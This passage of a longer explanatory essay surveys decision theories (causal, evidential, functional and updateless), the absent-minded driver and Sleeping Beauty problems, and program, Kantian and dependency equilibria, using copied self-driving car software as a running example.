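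CDT gets this case right, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it fails in a case where Death tells a man that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death has perfectly predicted which city the man will be in. The man can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. If he follows CDT, expecting to be in either city gives him a reason to choose the other. He can also pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death can't foresee, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving, an outcome he values at $1,000,000. A CDT agent declines the coin because he evaluates his options as if Death's location were independent of his choice, so he thinks he already has at least an even chance without it. An FDT agent would buy it. Many causalists deny that CDT gets such cases wrong.

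### Two programs and two whiteboards

The deterministic software twins mentioned earlier make a logical tie easier to understand. Suppose an AI program and its perfect copy run in separate simulations, too far apart for a signal to pass between them before they choose. Each sees an identical room with a whiteboard. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself, and cares only about its own money.

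A program that follows CDT and assigns a 99% probability to its copy keeping the $1,000 calculates an expected payoff of $10,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting. But if the program cooperates, so does its copy, and the program actually receives $1,000,000.

Whatever one program writes on its whiteboard, its copy writes too. Even if someone offered $10 million for making the two boards differ, no whim or trick would win the money, because the copy would have the same whim or try the same trick. This correlation can have no exceptions, unlike an ordinary statistical one, which allows for cases such as the smokers who lack the gene.

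This is a good reason to distrust the CDT calculation. It doesn't support FDT over EDT, because an EDT program would also cooperate, as would one that followed Kment's rule. It also doesn't prove that either program controls the other. A causalist can say that the same code and inputs determined what was written on both boards, and that neither program affected what the other wrote.

### Supposing a false output

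FDT has found little support among academic philosophers. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) says that no academic decision theorists accept it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. He recommended major revisions, and the journal rejected the paper. He later published his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018).

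One of Schwarz's objections is to the third step of the procedure. If the cars' software returns Defensive, that is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns Aggressive means supposing a mathematical falsehood. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. By that standard, if FDT recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million dollars. He also says that the theory doesn't specify which of the function's other outputs would change, such as whether software that returned Aggressive on a level road would also do so on a slope.

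Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians often reason sensibly about what would follow from a conjecture that may turn out to be false. They add that an FDT agent only needs to answer a narrow kind of question, such as what a predictor would have forecast if the agent's function had a different output. But they admit they have no general method. Pearl showed how to work out causal graphs from observation and experiment, and nobody has done the same for logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

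Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that would choose differently, a supposition that is at least possible. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a similar change, in which the agent imagines running a different function. They rejected it because a predictor forecasts what the agent's actual function will do. To keep the forecast accurate, the agent would have to imagine the predictor treating the actual function as if it behaved like the substitute, which brings back the impossible supposition.

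They also argue that causalists imagine something impossible when they suppose that a deterministic agent acts differently while its decision function stays the same. They compare this to supposing that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048. Schwarz replies that causalists don't suppose this, because when they imagine a person taking one box, they also imagine that her decision function returned "one box".

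Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, calls the difficulty grave in his replies to a later critique. He would consider it decisive if a rival theory could avoid it, but he doubts that any can, because an agent that is a computer program may be able to prove what it will do. Researchers have extended probability theory to agents that are uncertain about mathematics, but Demski says this work has so far produced something closer to EDT than to FDT.

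Exact copies are the easiest case. Anyone willing to draw the graph will represent the cars' shared program as a single node connected to both cars. When two programs are only similar, it is unclear what one would return if the other returned something else, and FDT's defenders have no agreed way to determine this.

### When do two machines run the same algorithm?

The philosopher Will MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a machine runs. Imagine a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It computes the negative of each sum if the sign means what it does here, or the same sums in a different notation if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. MacAskill thinks the choice between these readings is arbitrary, so FDT's advice is arbitrary too. On most accounts of computation,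 a physical process also runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to mirror an agent's decision function, an agent following FDT would have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice.

Demski accepts that a satisfactory account must rule out such cases. He is less troubled that the account may depend on the agent's point of view, because the probabilities an agent assigns already do. He also thinks philosophers need facts about computation for other purposes, such as saying which systems can suffer.

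The calculator objection is weak for two cars with the same code, hardware and sensor readings. We must assign both cars the same algorithm unless we interpret identical signals in two different ways. The objection is stronger when the systems are built differently, as a predictor and the person it predicts usually are.

MacAskill points out that a predictor may not run anything like your algorithm and might know only that you are Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box. FDT would then presumably treat the correlation as a coincidence and recommend taking both boxes. Demski is willing to accept this for weak predictors, but MacAskill thinks it removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. The same question arises with language models. When models from different companies give matching wrong answers, an EDT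 agent can use the match once it has accounted for everything else it knows. An FDT agent also has to find out whether the models compute their answers in the same way.

MacAskill also describes a series of cases. In the first, a simple physical process, like the gene, both influences people's choices and fills the box. Small changes gradually turn this process into a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Demski replies that every theory of expected value switches abruptly when one option's score overtakes another's. But the options are almost equally good at that point, so the switch makes little difference to expected value. This would hold in MacAskill's series only if logical dependence came in degrees, and FDT doesn't yet provide a measure of it.

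### Do FDT agents do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by its results. They say they know of no "fair" problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory. A problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it. However, they have no precise definition of fairness, and MacAskill notes that supporters of different theories also disagree about which act yields more in the standard cases.

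Schwarz devised a case in which sharing an algorithm makes an FDT agent worse off. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that. One commenter replied that the story is inconsistent if father and son are certain to choose alike. Schwarz answered that he meant the match to be only likely.

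He also thinks designers can get cooperation more simply by building CDT agents that care about others. If each car valued the other's payoff as much as its own, the outcome would be worth 4 to each when both are Defensive, 3 when they differ and 2 when both are Aggressive, so Defensive would be dominant. This would suit a manufacturer that can choose what its cars value, but it doesn't help a car that cares only about its owner and meets its copy.

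MacAskill proposes using CDT to judge dispositions as well as acts. Defecting can then be the right act even if you should become someone who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what sort of person you are.

### Threats that come too late

FDT agents are hard to blackmail. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the victim pays $1,000. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Once the threat has arrived, CDT and EDT agents pay. An FDT agent reasons that if its function returned "pay", it would always receive the threat and lose $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, so the agent refuses even after receiving the threat. If she made this mistake more than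 0.1% of the time, it would pay.

Conitzer describes a case in which the FDT agent is the extorter. An entity that predicts your actions perfectly will give you $100 if it believes that you would otherwise do something disastrous to everyone, at a cost equivalent to $1,000. You learn of this only after it has decided not to pay. According to Conitzer, who discussed the case with Levinstein and Soares, an FDT agent should still carry out the disastrous act. If your function returned "disaster", the entity would have foreseen this and paid, and there would have been no disaster. Conitzer finds this unacceptable, though he thinks FDT's general approach has some merit.

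FDT recommends causing the disaster even when the predictor sometimes errs, so a defender can't rule the situation out by saying that a perfect predictor would never have refused an FDT agent. Suppose the predictor is wrong with probability e about either kind of agent. An agent disposed to cause the disaster gets $100 when the predictor is right and loses $1,000 when it is wrong, for an average of 100 − 1,100e. An agent disposed to refrain gets $100 only when the predictor is wrong, for an average of 100e. The first disposition is better whenever e is below 1/12, or about 8%. At an error rate of 5%, roughly one FDT agent in twenty would be refused and then cause a disaster that gained it nothing.

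In MacAskill's version, you face two boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. Taking the left box means burning to death, and taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who makes one mistake in a trillion trillion, put the bomb there because she expected you to go right. FDT recommends the left box, since if your function returned "left" there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows exactly what each act will lead to should take the one with the better result. Demski compares the person facing the bomb to a gambler who lost a bet that was still a good one because the odds were excellent. Schwarz rejects this kind of reply. He writes that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for a man who has already received a blackmail threat.

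These cases are a problem for only one part of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in their theory, unlike in CDT, the agent intervenes on its function's output instead of its act, and it doesn't use what it observes to rule out possibilities. The second change leads the agent to take the box with the bomb or to punish an entity that has already refused. Two cars that are copies of each other need only the first change. When each car chooses, it doesn't know what the other will do, so playing Defensive never requires it to ignore something it has seen.

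## What changes when an agent chooses a policy instead of a single act?

When an agent chooses a policy instead of a single act, it considers what rule it should follow in every situation it may face, not just what it should do now. It assumes that every instance of it will follow that rule.

People who write software for many cars already choose a policy instead of single acts. Conitzer notes that under any decision theory, whoever designs an algorithm for one or more agents has a strong ability to commit them to a policy and might as well use it. It can be unclear how many agents the designer is creating, because cars of one make may receive the same updates and learn from each other's recorded data.

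It is less clear whether a car that is already on the road and has just observed something should reason as its designer did. Economists have studied this question using the example of a forgetful driver who makes two decisions on one trip. Both decisions serve the same interests, so the example isolates the effect of choosing a policy.

### The absent-minded driver

The example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man driving home at night comes to two crossings that look the same. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second takes him home and is worth 4, and continuing past both is worth 1. When he reaches a crossing, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

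Since the crossings look alike, his policy is a single number p, the probability of continuing at any crossing. Its value is

(1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p².

His expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Without randomising, his best option is to always continue, which yields 1. To get home he must continue once and then turn off, and because he can't tell the two places apart, he can act differently at them only by randomising.

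Suppose he sets out with the policy of 2/3 and reaches a crossing. In every three trips he reaches the first crossing three times and the second twice on average, so he gives 3/5 to being at the first. He now considers changing only what he does here:

- Turning off: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- Continuing: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The 2 in the second line is the value of reaching the other crossing and following the policy there (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1). Both acts score the same, so he has no reason to abandon the policy. The score is above 4/3 only because he averages over crossings, so a trip that reaches both counts twice.

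This is causal reasoning, because it holds fixed what the driver does at the other crossing. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that planning and acting involve different considerations, but deny any paradox or inconsistency. They add in *The Forgetful Passenger* that the optimal decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

A conflict appears if he assumes that his choice sets what he does at both crossings but still gives 3/5 to being at the first. A new probability q of continuing then seems to be worth

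3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q) = (8 + 6q − 9q²)/5.

This is highest at q = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. But if he drove by that rule, he would average only 1 per trip. He mistakenly counts the longer trips twice, because the belief of 3/5 already gives extra weight to trips that reach both crossings, and he then credits his choice at each crossing with its effects at both.

If the driver can't randomise, even causal reasoning disagrees with the best plan. In a passage from Piccione and Rubinstein in the notes *paradox of the absentminded driver*, he plans always to continue, so he assigns probability 1/2 to being at the first crossing. Turning off then seems to be worth 2, and continuing 1. But if he concludes that he would have turned off at any earlier crossing, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

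Itzhak Gilboa argues in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* that problems like the absent-minded driver's arise from a bad model, and that a model should not treat two decision points on the same path as indistinguishable. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, sort the replies to their article by what the driver controls. Aumann and his co-authors let him control only his present act, while Gilboa treats him as two agents.

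### Why causal reasoning can support the best policy

The agreement at 2/3 arises because the effect of raising p slightly is the sum of its effects at the two crossings. By continuing instead of turning off, the driver gains 4 − 3p at the first crossing, which he always reaches, and loses 3 at the second, which he reaches with probability p. The value of his policy therefore changes at the rate (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, which is zero when p = 2/3.

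The weights 1 and p also give the belief of 3/5 when p is 2/3. If a causal reasoner with that belief could gain by changing one act, a small change to the policy would also raise its value, so the policy would not have been the best. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved a general version of this result for agents without memory.

The reverse doesn't hold, because causal reasoning can also support a policy that isn't the best. Suppose a forgetful agent acts twice, and gets 3 for choosing B both times, 1 for choosing A both times and 0 for choosing one of each. If its policy is always to choose A, changing only one act would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. Causal reasoning therefore supports always choosing A, although always choosing B is better.

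Taylor's result also assumes that all the acts share a single payoff. It applies to a manufacturer's fleet if every car is designed to maximize the fleet's total payoff, but not to two cars that are each designed to benefit only their own owner.

### Sleeping Beauty

The driver's belief of 3/5 is a self-locating belief, meaning a belief about where or when one is. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the Monday awakening. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

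Halfers answer 1/2, since she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing new. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated every week, a third of all awakenings would follow heads. In Conitzer's version of the problem, an AI takes over a car only in dangerous situations and keeps no record of them. Half the cars have careful drivers, who get into one such situation, and half have careless drivers, who get into two. When the AI takes over, it has to judge how likely the driver is to be careful.

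Philosophers have tested the two answers with Dutch books, sets of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Here is one against some halfers:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Bet at each awakening | +10 | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT considers every bet fair and loses 5 for certain. A halfer who follows EDT reasons that if she accepts now, she also accepts at any other awakening. She therefore values the waking bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and refuses it. A thirder who follows CDT values it at 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.3, and also refuses.

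According to Conitzer, the philosopher Rachael Briggs proved in 2010 that, for a class of such problems, no Dutch book works against thirders who follow CDT or halfers who follow EDT. A thirder who follows EDT double-counts as the driver did. She believes tails is twice as likely as heads, and she also counts the payoff from both tails awakenings. She will therefore accept a bet that loses 30 on heads and wins 10 at each awakening on tails, for an average loss of 5 per experiment.

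The same pairings work for the driver. He can weight each trip by the number of crossings it reaches, as a thirder would, or leave the trips' probabilities unchanged and split each longer trip's probability evenly between its two crossings, as a halfer would. Under the best policy, the halfer's method gives a probability of 2/3 to being at the first crossing. For each case, the table shows the probability of continuing that he settles on if his belief always fits his policy, and what that policy is worth.

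| | Weights trips by crossings | Leaves trip probabilities unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes only this act (CDT) | 0.67, worth 1.33 | 0.74, worth 1.32 |
| Conditions on the whole policy (EDT) | 0.53, worth 1.28 | 0.67, worth 1.33 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer later found that the same two pairings fit the best policy in general games of imperfect recall, in which players forget things they once knew.

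Conitzer had argued in 2015, however, that EDT is open to a Dutch book in a slightly wider class of problems, whether Beauty is a halfer or a thirder. His argument assumes that her choice is evidence of what she would do when she has different but symmetrical information. An example shows how this reasoning can lead to a loss. Beauty wakes on both days and forgets the first awakening before the second. With probability 1/2, one room is white and the other is black. Otherwise, one is grey and the other is equally likely to be white or black. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can take a bet that wins 10 if the two rooms are white and black and loses 30 if one is grey.

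When she wakes in a white room, halfers and thirders agree that there is a 2/3 chance that the other room is black. Under CDT, the bet's expected value is 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 30, or about −3.3. Under EDT, accepting in a white room is evidence that she also accepts in a black one, so the expected value is 2/3 × 20 − 1/3 × 30, or about +3.3, and she accepts. Yet accepting in both colours loses 5 on average, because the chance of one white room and one black room was initially only 1/2. If she also takes a fair bet on Sunday that loses 25 in the white-and-black case and wins 25 otherwise, she is certain to lose 5 overall.

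If Beauty compared whole policies using Sunday's probabilities, she would refuse the bet in both colours and wouldn't need to settle on 1/2 or 1/3. Conitzer considers a similar approach for AI systems but points out that in complex enough environments, it sometimes helps enormously to form beliefs first and base decisions on them. He suggests that the choice of self-locating beliefs may not matter in practice as long as designers pair them with the right decision theory.

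### Conditioning on an act or on a whole policy

Evidentialists also have to decide how much of their own future behaviour to treat as evidence. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes two answers for an agent that alternates between acting and observing. Let h be the agent's history, a its next act, e its next observation and π its plan for everything after that.

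- Action-evidential theory uses P(e | h, a).
- Policy-evidential theory uses P(e | h, a, π).

One example involves a parasite that attracts its hosts to cats. The agent has the parasite with probability 1/2. Being sick lowers its utility by 10, and seeing a doctor in advance to cure the infection lowers it by 4. An agent that doesn't see the doctor always meets a kitten if it is healthy, but only 20% of the time if it is infected. Petting the kitten raises utility by 1. Infected agents pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%, so both evidential theories recommend leaving it alone.

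An action-evidential agent that skips the doctor expects a 40% chance of falling sick without meeting a kitten. In the other 60% of cases, it meets one and leaves it alone, after which its risk of infection is 1/21. Skipping the doctor therefore scores 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. Seeing the doctor scores −4, so the agent goes.

Before any kitten appears, a policy-evidential agent also takes into account that it would leave one alone. This lowers the probability it assigns to being infected from 50% to 11/31, or about 35%. By its estimate, skipping the doctor then scores about −3.5, so it stays at home. But half of all agents are infected whatever they plan to do, so staying at home and leaving kittens alone actually scores −5 on average. In this case, conditioning on the whole policy makes EDT's ostrich problem worse.

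Causal theories give the same recommendations whether an agent chooses a policy or a single act. This is because, as Everitt and colleagues prove, intervening on the agent's later acts gives it no information about its next observation.

The policy-evidential agent isn't committed to the plan it would have chosen at the start, because it still learns from its history. Like any EDT agent, it would take both of Newcomb's boxes after seeing what the opaque one holds. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a policy of looking and then taking only the opaque box has an expected payoff of $990,000 before the agent looks. But the agent foresees that it wouldn't follow this policy, so it decides not to look.

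### Separating a decision from its rule

The parasite case and the looking case involve different changes to a decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs to separate these changes. An ordinary causal graph has a node D for what the agent does. A mechanised graph adds a node above D for the decision rule, which determines how D responds to what the agent observes. It also adds nodes for the mechanisms behind other features of the situation.

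In a diagram of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's decision rule to the mechanism that produces the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues recommend that predictions always depend on the rule, not the act. If they depended on the act, an agent who could see into both boxes could make every prediction false by taking one box only when the million is missing.

Decision theories differ in two ways. The first is how the agent considers a hypothetical choice. It can condition on the choice, intervene in a physical causal graph, or intervene in a graph whose arrows also represent logical dependence, as FDT does. The second is whether the agent uses its observations when it scores its options. An updateful agent conditions on what it has seen and chooses an act, while an updateless agent chooses a decision rule without conditioning on what it has seen.

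| | Newcomb | Newcomb, both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The table shows that choosing a policy isn't enough to make a car cooperate with its copy. Updateless CDT takes one box because the agent's rule causes the prediction. But one car's rule doesn't physically cause the other's, since both come from the same source code. To cooperate, the car must treat its rule as evidence about the other car's rule, or as logically tied to it. The manufacturer needs neither assumption, because its choice physically causes both cars' rules.

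MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT could probably replace FDT in practice. It needs only statistical information, so it avoids FDT's problem of working out which things depend logically on which others. They say the two theories seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking gene. The parasite case has the same structure, so a designer who chose updateless EDT would have to make sure that the policy isn't evidence of a fixed fact, such as an infection.

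### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent is a program that receives an input and has to return an output. On receiving its input, it

1. keeps its original probabilities for the ways the world might be, instead of ruling some out because of the input
2. works out, for each output it could return to this input, what would happen in each of those possible worlds, including wherever a copy or simulation of it runs
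3. returns the output with the highest average value under the original probabilities.

The input still matters because it determines which output the agent is choosing. An updateless car that detects fog can slow down, because "slow down in fog" is part of a good policy.

In a later version, the agent chooses the best complete table of inputs and outputs, then gives the output listed for its own input. This helps when copies with different inputs must divide a task, because the best output for one input can depend on the output for another.

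In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver following UDT chooses the p that maximises 4p − 3p² and uses it at each crossing. He never has to ask which crossing he is at.

MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai meant the theory to be evidential, but they think its idea of dependence is closer to the logical kind used in FDT. Neither theory has a full formal definition, which makes them hard to compare.

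### When the policy requires a worse act

The main objection to policy-level reasoning is that a good policy can require an act that the agent knows is worse for it now. Earlier examples were the box with the bomb and the disaster that comes too late to be used for extortion. A milder example arises if one of the two cars, picked at random, chooses first and the other sees what it did before choosing.

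If the first car has played Defensive, the second gets 3 by playing Aggressive and 2 by playing Defensive. CDT and EDT both recommend Aggressive, since the second car already knows what the first car did. A first car that foresees this also plays Aggressive, so both get 1. If all cars follow the policy of playing Defensive when going first and copying the other car when going second, each gets 2. A policy of playing Defensive when going first and Aggressive when going second averages 1.5. The best of these policies therefore requires the second car to accept 2 when it could be certain of getting 3.

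Defenders of policies reply that followers of CDT and EDT would often choose to bind themselves to such acts in advance. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, agents who will take both boxes expect $11,000. If they could bind themselves beforehand to leave the thousand whenever they see the million, they would expect $990,010. Everitt and colleagues describe a CDT agent facing the usual version of the problem that pays $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes.

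In 2004 the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne drew a different lesson from such cases. They thought that if a theory leads to disaster only for people who can't bind themselves to a plan, the fault lies in that inability, not in the theory. In their best-known example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself, she would stop after some finite number.

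Meacham (2010) rejects this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that if Eve would do well when she can bind herself, that doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice when she can't, because the two decisions are different. He agrees that a theory isn't at fault for a bad result that no theory could have avoided, but some theories can avoid this one. They include what he calls cohesive decision theory, which tells agents to act as they would have bound themselves to act, given their initial beliefs.

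Meacham's rule goes further than resolute choice, the view of Edward McClennen and others that a person who has adopted a good plan can rationally carry it out even when a different act now looks better. The rule doesn't require the person to have made a plan.

One objection to Meacham's rule is that an agent shouldn't defer to its initial beliefs when it now knows more. Meacham answers that the agent's policy does use the new knowledge, because it can assign a different act to each state of information. He adds that it begs the question to define the reasonable act as the one with the highest expected value by current beliefs. These replies show that his rule is coherent, but they won't persuade someone who sees a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other. Meacham acknowledges that leaving the thousand is counterintuitive.

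It is also unclear which initial beliefs should count. Meacham prefers the beliefs the agent ought to have had with no evidence, rather than those it happened to start with. For the cars, the manufacturer's beliefs when it released the software are an obvious choice. Meacham also sketches a version for different agents, in which each agent follows its part of the best overall assignment of strategies. That version needs a single set of starting probabilities that is right for all of them.

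In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a policy-based form of CDT that doesn't condition on certain observations, and argues that this is an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances. The second car can't credibly promise to return a Defensive move if it will reconsider as soon as it sees one. An assurance only helps if the other party can tell which policy the agent follows, as the first car can if it knows that both run the same software.

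A policy can also fail because the agent doesn't stick to it. Meacham gives the example of an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory tells her to go, even though she will probably drink. A manufacturer can avoid this problem by programming the cars to follow the policy. A car that makes a new choice at each encounter has to consider whether it will follow the policy it is evaluating.

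## How similar must two agents be before cooperation pays?

Two cars of the same make may run different software releases or see the same road from different angles. For a car that treats its own choice as evidence about what the other will do, the useful measure of similarity is the dependence, Δ. This is the probability that the other car plays Defensive given that this one does, minus the probability that it plays Defensive given that this one plays Aggressive. Δ is 1 for exact copies and 0 for cars that choose independently.

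Let p be the chance that the other car is Defensive given that this one is, and q the chance given that this one is Aggressive. With the cars' payoffs, the scores are:

- Defensive: 2p
- Aggressive: 2q + 1

Defensive scores higher when 2(p − q) > 1, so Δ = p − q must be above 1/2. More generally, if cooperating always lowers an agent's score by c and the other agent's cooperation always raises it by B, cooperating scores higher when Δ × B > c.

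This rule gives the earlier 75% threshold. If the cars match with probability m whichever act this car chooses, then p = m and q = 1 − m, so Δ = 2m − 1, which is above 1/2 when m is above 75%. Suppose instead that the other car follows this car's choice with probability b, and otherwise plays Defensive some fixed fraction of the time. The fixed part adds equally to p and q, so Δ = b and the threshold is a 50% chance of following. The two thresholds describe the same similarity, since a car that follows half the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin matches this car in 75% of encounters.

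A high rate of matching isn't enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Two unrelated cars that each play Defensive 95% of the time match in 90.5% of encounters (0.95² + 0.05²), but Δ is 0, so each would do better playing Aggressive.

Biologists know the same inequality as Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton, who published the theory behind it in 1964. A gene for helping relatives spreads when r × B > c, where c is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is their relatedness. If the gene is rare, a carrier's full sibling has about a 50% chance of carrying it and a non-carrier's sibling has almost no chance, so r is 1/2. For first cousins, r is 1/8. Full siblings playing the cars' game would be exactly at the threshold. But Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread, not what an animal should choose. Selection depends on how carriers and non-carriers actually fare,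 whereas an evidentialist car must first condition on everything else it knows.

### Programs that cooperate only with exact copies

Game theorists have found a way for copies to cooperate without evidential reasoning. Two people each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. Conitzer and Oesterheld trace it to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988, Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz, who introduced the concept of program equilibrium, in 2004.

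With the cars' payoffs, two people who submit this program get 2 each. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the person who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium. A causalist can accept this result, because each person's choice of program affects what the other person's program does.

The arrangement is fragile because an extra space or a renamed variable ends cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI-run charitable funds with $10,000 each to allocate. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2, but each values a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. A fund that moves a dollar from streets to climate loses 1 and the other fund gains 2, the same as when a car cooperates in the cars' game. Both funds would gain if they both gave to climate charities, but their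 programs may contain different code for their different causes and so fail the test.

Later programs can cooperate despite such differences. Some cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. Another, called εGroundedFairBot, cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. When it meets itself, each simulation starts another until one cooperates by the 1% chance, and the others copy it. With the cars' payoffs, a program that always defects against εGroundedFairBot would average 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, while a program that cooperates gets 2.

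These programs must still read each other's code, which is rarely possible in practice. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) add in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that this is awkward for neural networks, because at least one would have to take as input a network at least as large as itself.

### Kantian equilibrium

In *Kantian Equilibrium*, the economist John Roemer (2010) replaces the question "what if I alone did this?" with "what if we all did?". He defines a set of contributions as a Kantian equilibrium if no player would like everyone to multiply their contributions by the same factor. The name comes from Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could will everyone to follow. If each car's contribution is its probability of playing Defensive, both cars prefer to scale any shared probability up to 1.

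Players can both gain from cooperating even if they want different things and contribute different amounts. Suppose two neighbours maintain a shared road. Each hour of work by either one is worth 4 to the first neighbour and 9 to the second, and working E hours reduces a person's own payoff by E²/2. If each takes the other's hours as fixed, they work 4 and 9 hours, for payoffs of 44 and 76.5. In the Kantian equilibrium, where neither would want both to scale their hours by the same factor, they work 10 and 15 hours, for payoffs of 50 and 112.5. If both multiplied those hours by r, the first neighbour would get 100r − 50r² and the second would get 225r − 112.5r², and both payoffs are highest at r = 1.

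Roemer proves that Kantian equilibria are Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Roemer (2018) also considers a simpler version in which everyone makes the same contribution, but notes that such an equilibrium generally doesn't exist when players' preferences differ.

Kantian equilibrium, treated as an account of correlated decisions, assumes perfect dependence between the agents' choices. The first neighbour must reason as if the second would also work 10% less if the first did. If the second would work 15 hours regardless, the first would do better by cutting back to 4 hours, which gives a payoff of 68.

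### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed dependency equilibrium, which allows any degree of dependence between the players' acts. His *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) aimed to show that cooperating in a single prisoner's dilemma can be rational. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that players in a dependency equilibrium maximize their expected payoff conditional on their own act, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium simply maximize their expected payoff.

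A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of acts. Every act with positive probability must give the player who takes it the highest expected payoff conditional on that act. Suppose both cars play Defensive with probability 0.99 and both play Aggressive with probability 0.01. A car then expects 2 if it plays Defensive and 1 if it plays Aggressive. The 0.01 is needed only because one can't condition on an act that never happens. Spohn's definition lets this probability shrink towards zero. In the limit, both cars always play Defensive, and this is a dependency equilibrium. Spohn (2003) found in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* that joint cooperation is the Pareto-optimal dependency equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

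Both cars always playing Aggressive is also a dependency equilibrium. There are also equilibria in which each car sometimes plays each act. These require Δ to be exactly 1/2, since otherwise one act would score higher than the other. For example, the cars could both play Defensive with probability 3/8, both play Aggressive with probability 3/8, and mismatch in each of the two possible ways with probability 1/8.

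Correlated equilibrium, the more familiar concept in game theory, also allows players' acts to be correlated, for instance when a mediator sends each player a recommendation. But *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) points out that a player who considers ignoring the recommendation holds the others' acts fixed, so dominance arguments still apply.

Treutlein interprets the probabilities in a dependency equilibrium as players' beliefs about one another, because players who randomized would usually act independently. He extends Spohn's theorem that a set of acts is a dependency equilibrium if it makes some players better off than a Nash equilibrium would and none worse off. The concept therefore excludes very little. According to *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025), Nash equilibria are typically isolated points, while dependency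 equilibria form a set of high dimension. Spohn's theory can show that a car's cooperation fits its beliefs about the other car, but not whether those beliefs are reasonable.

### Cars that can see how different they are

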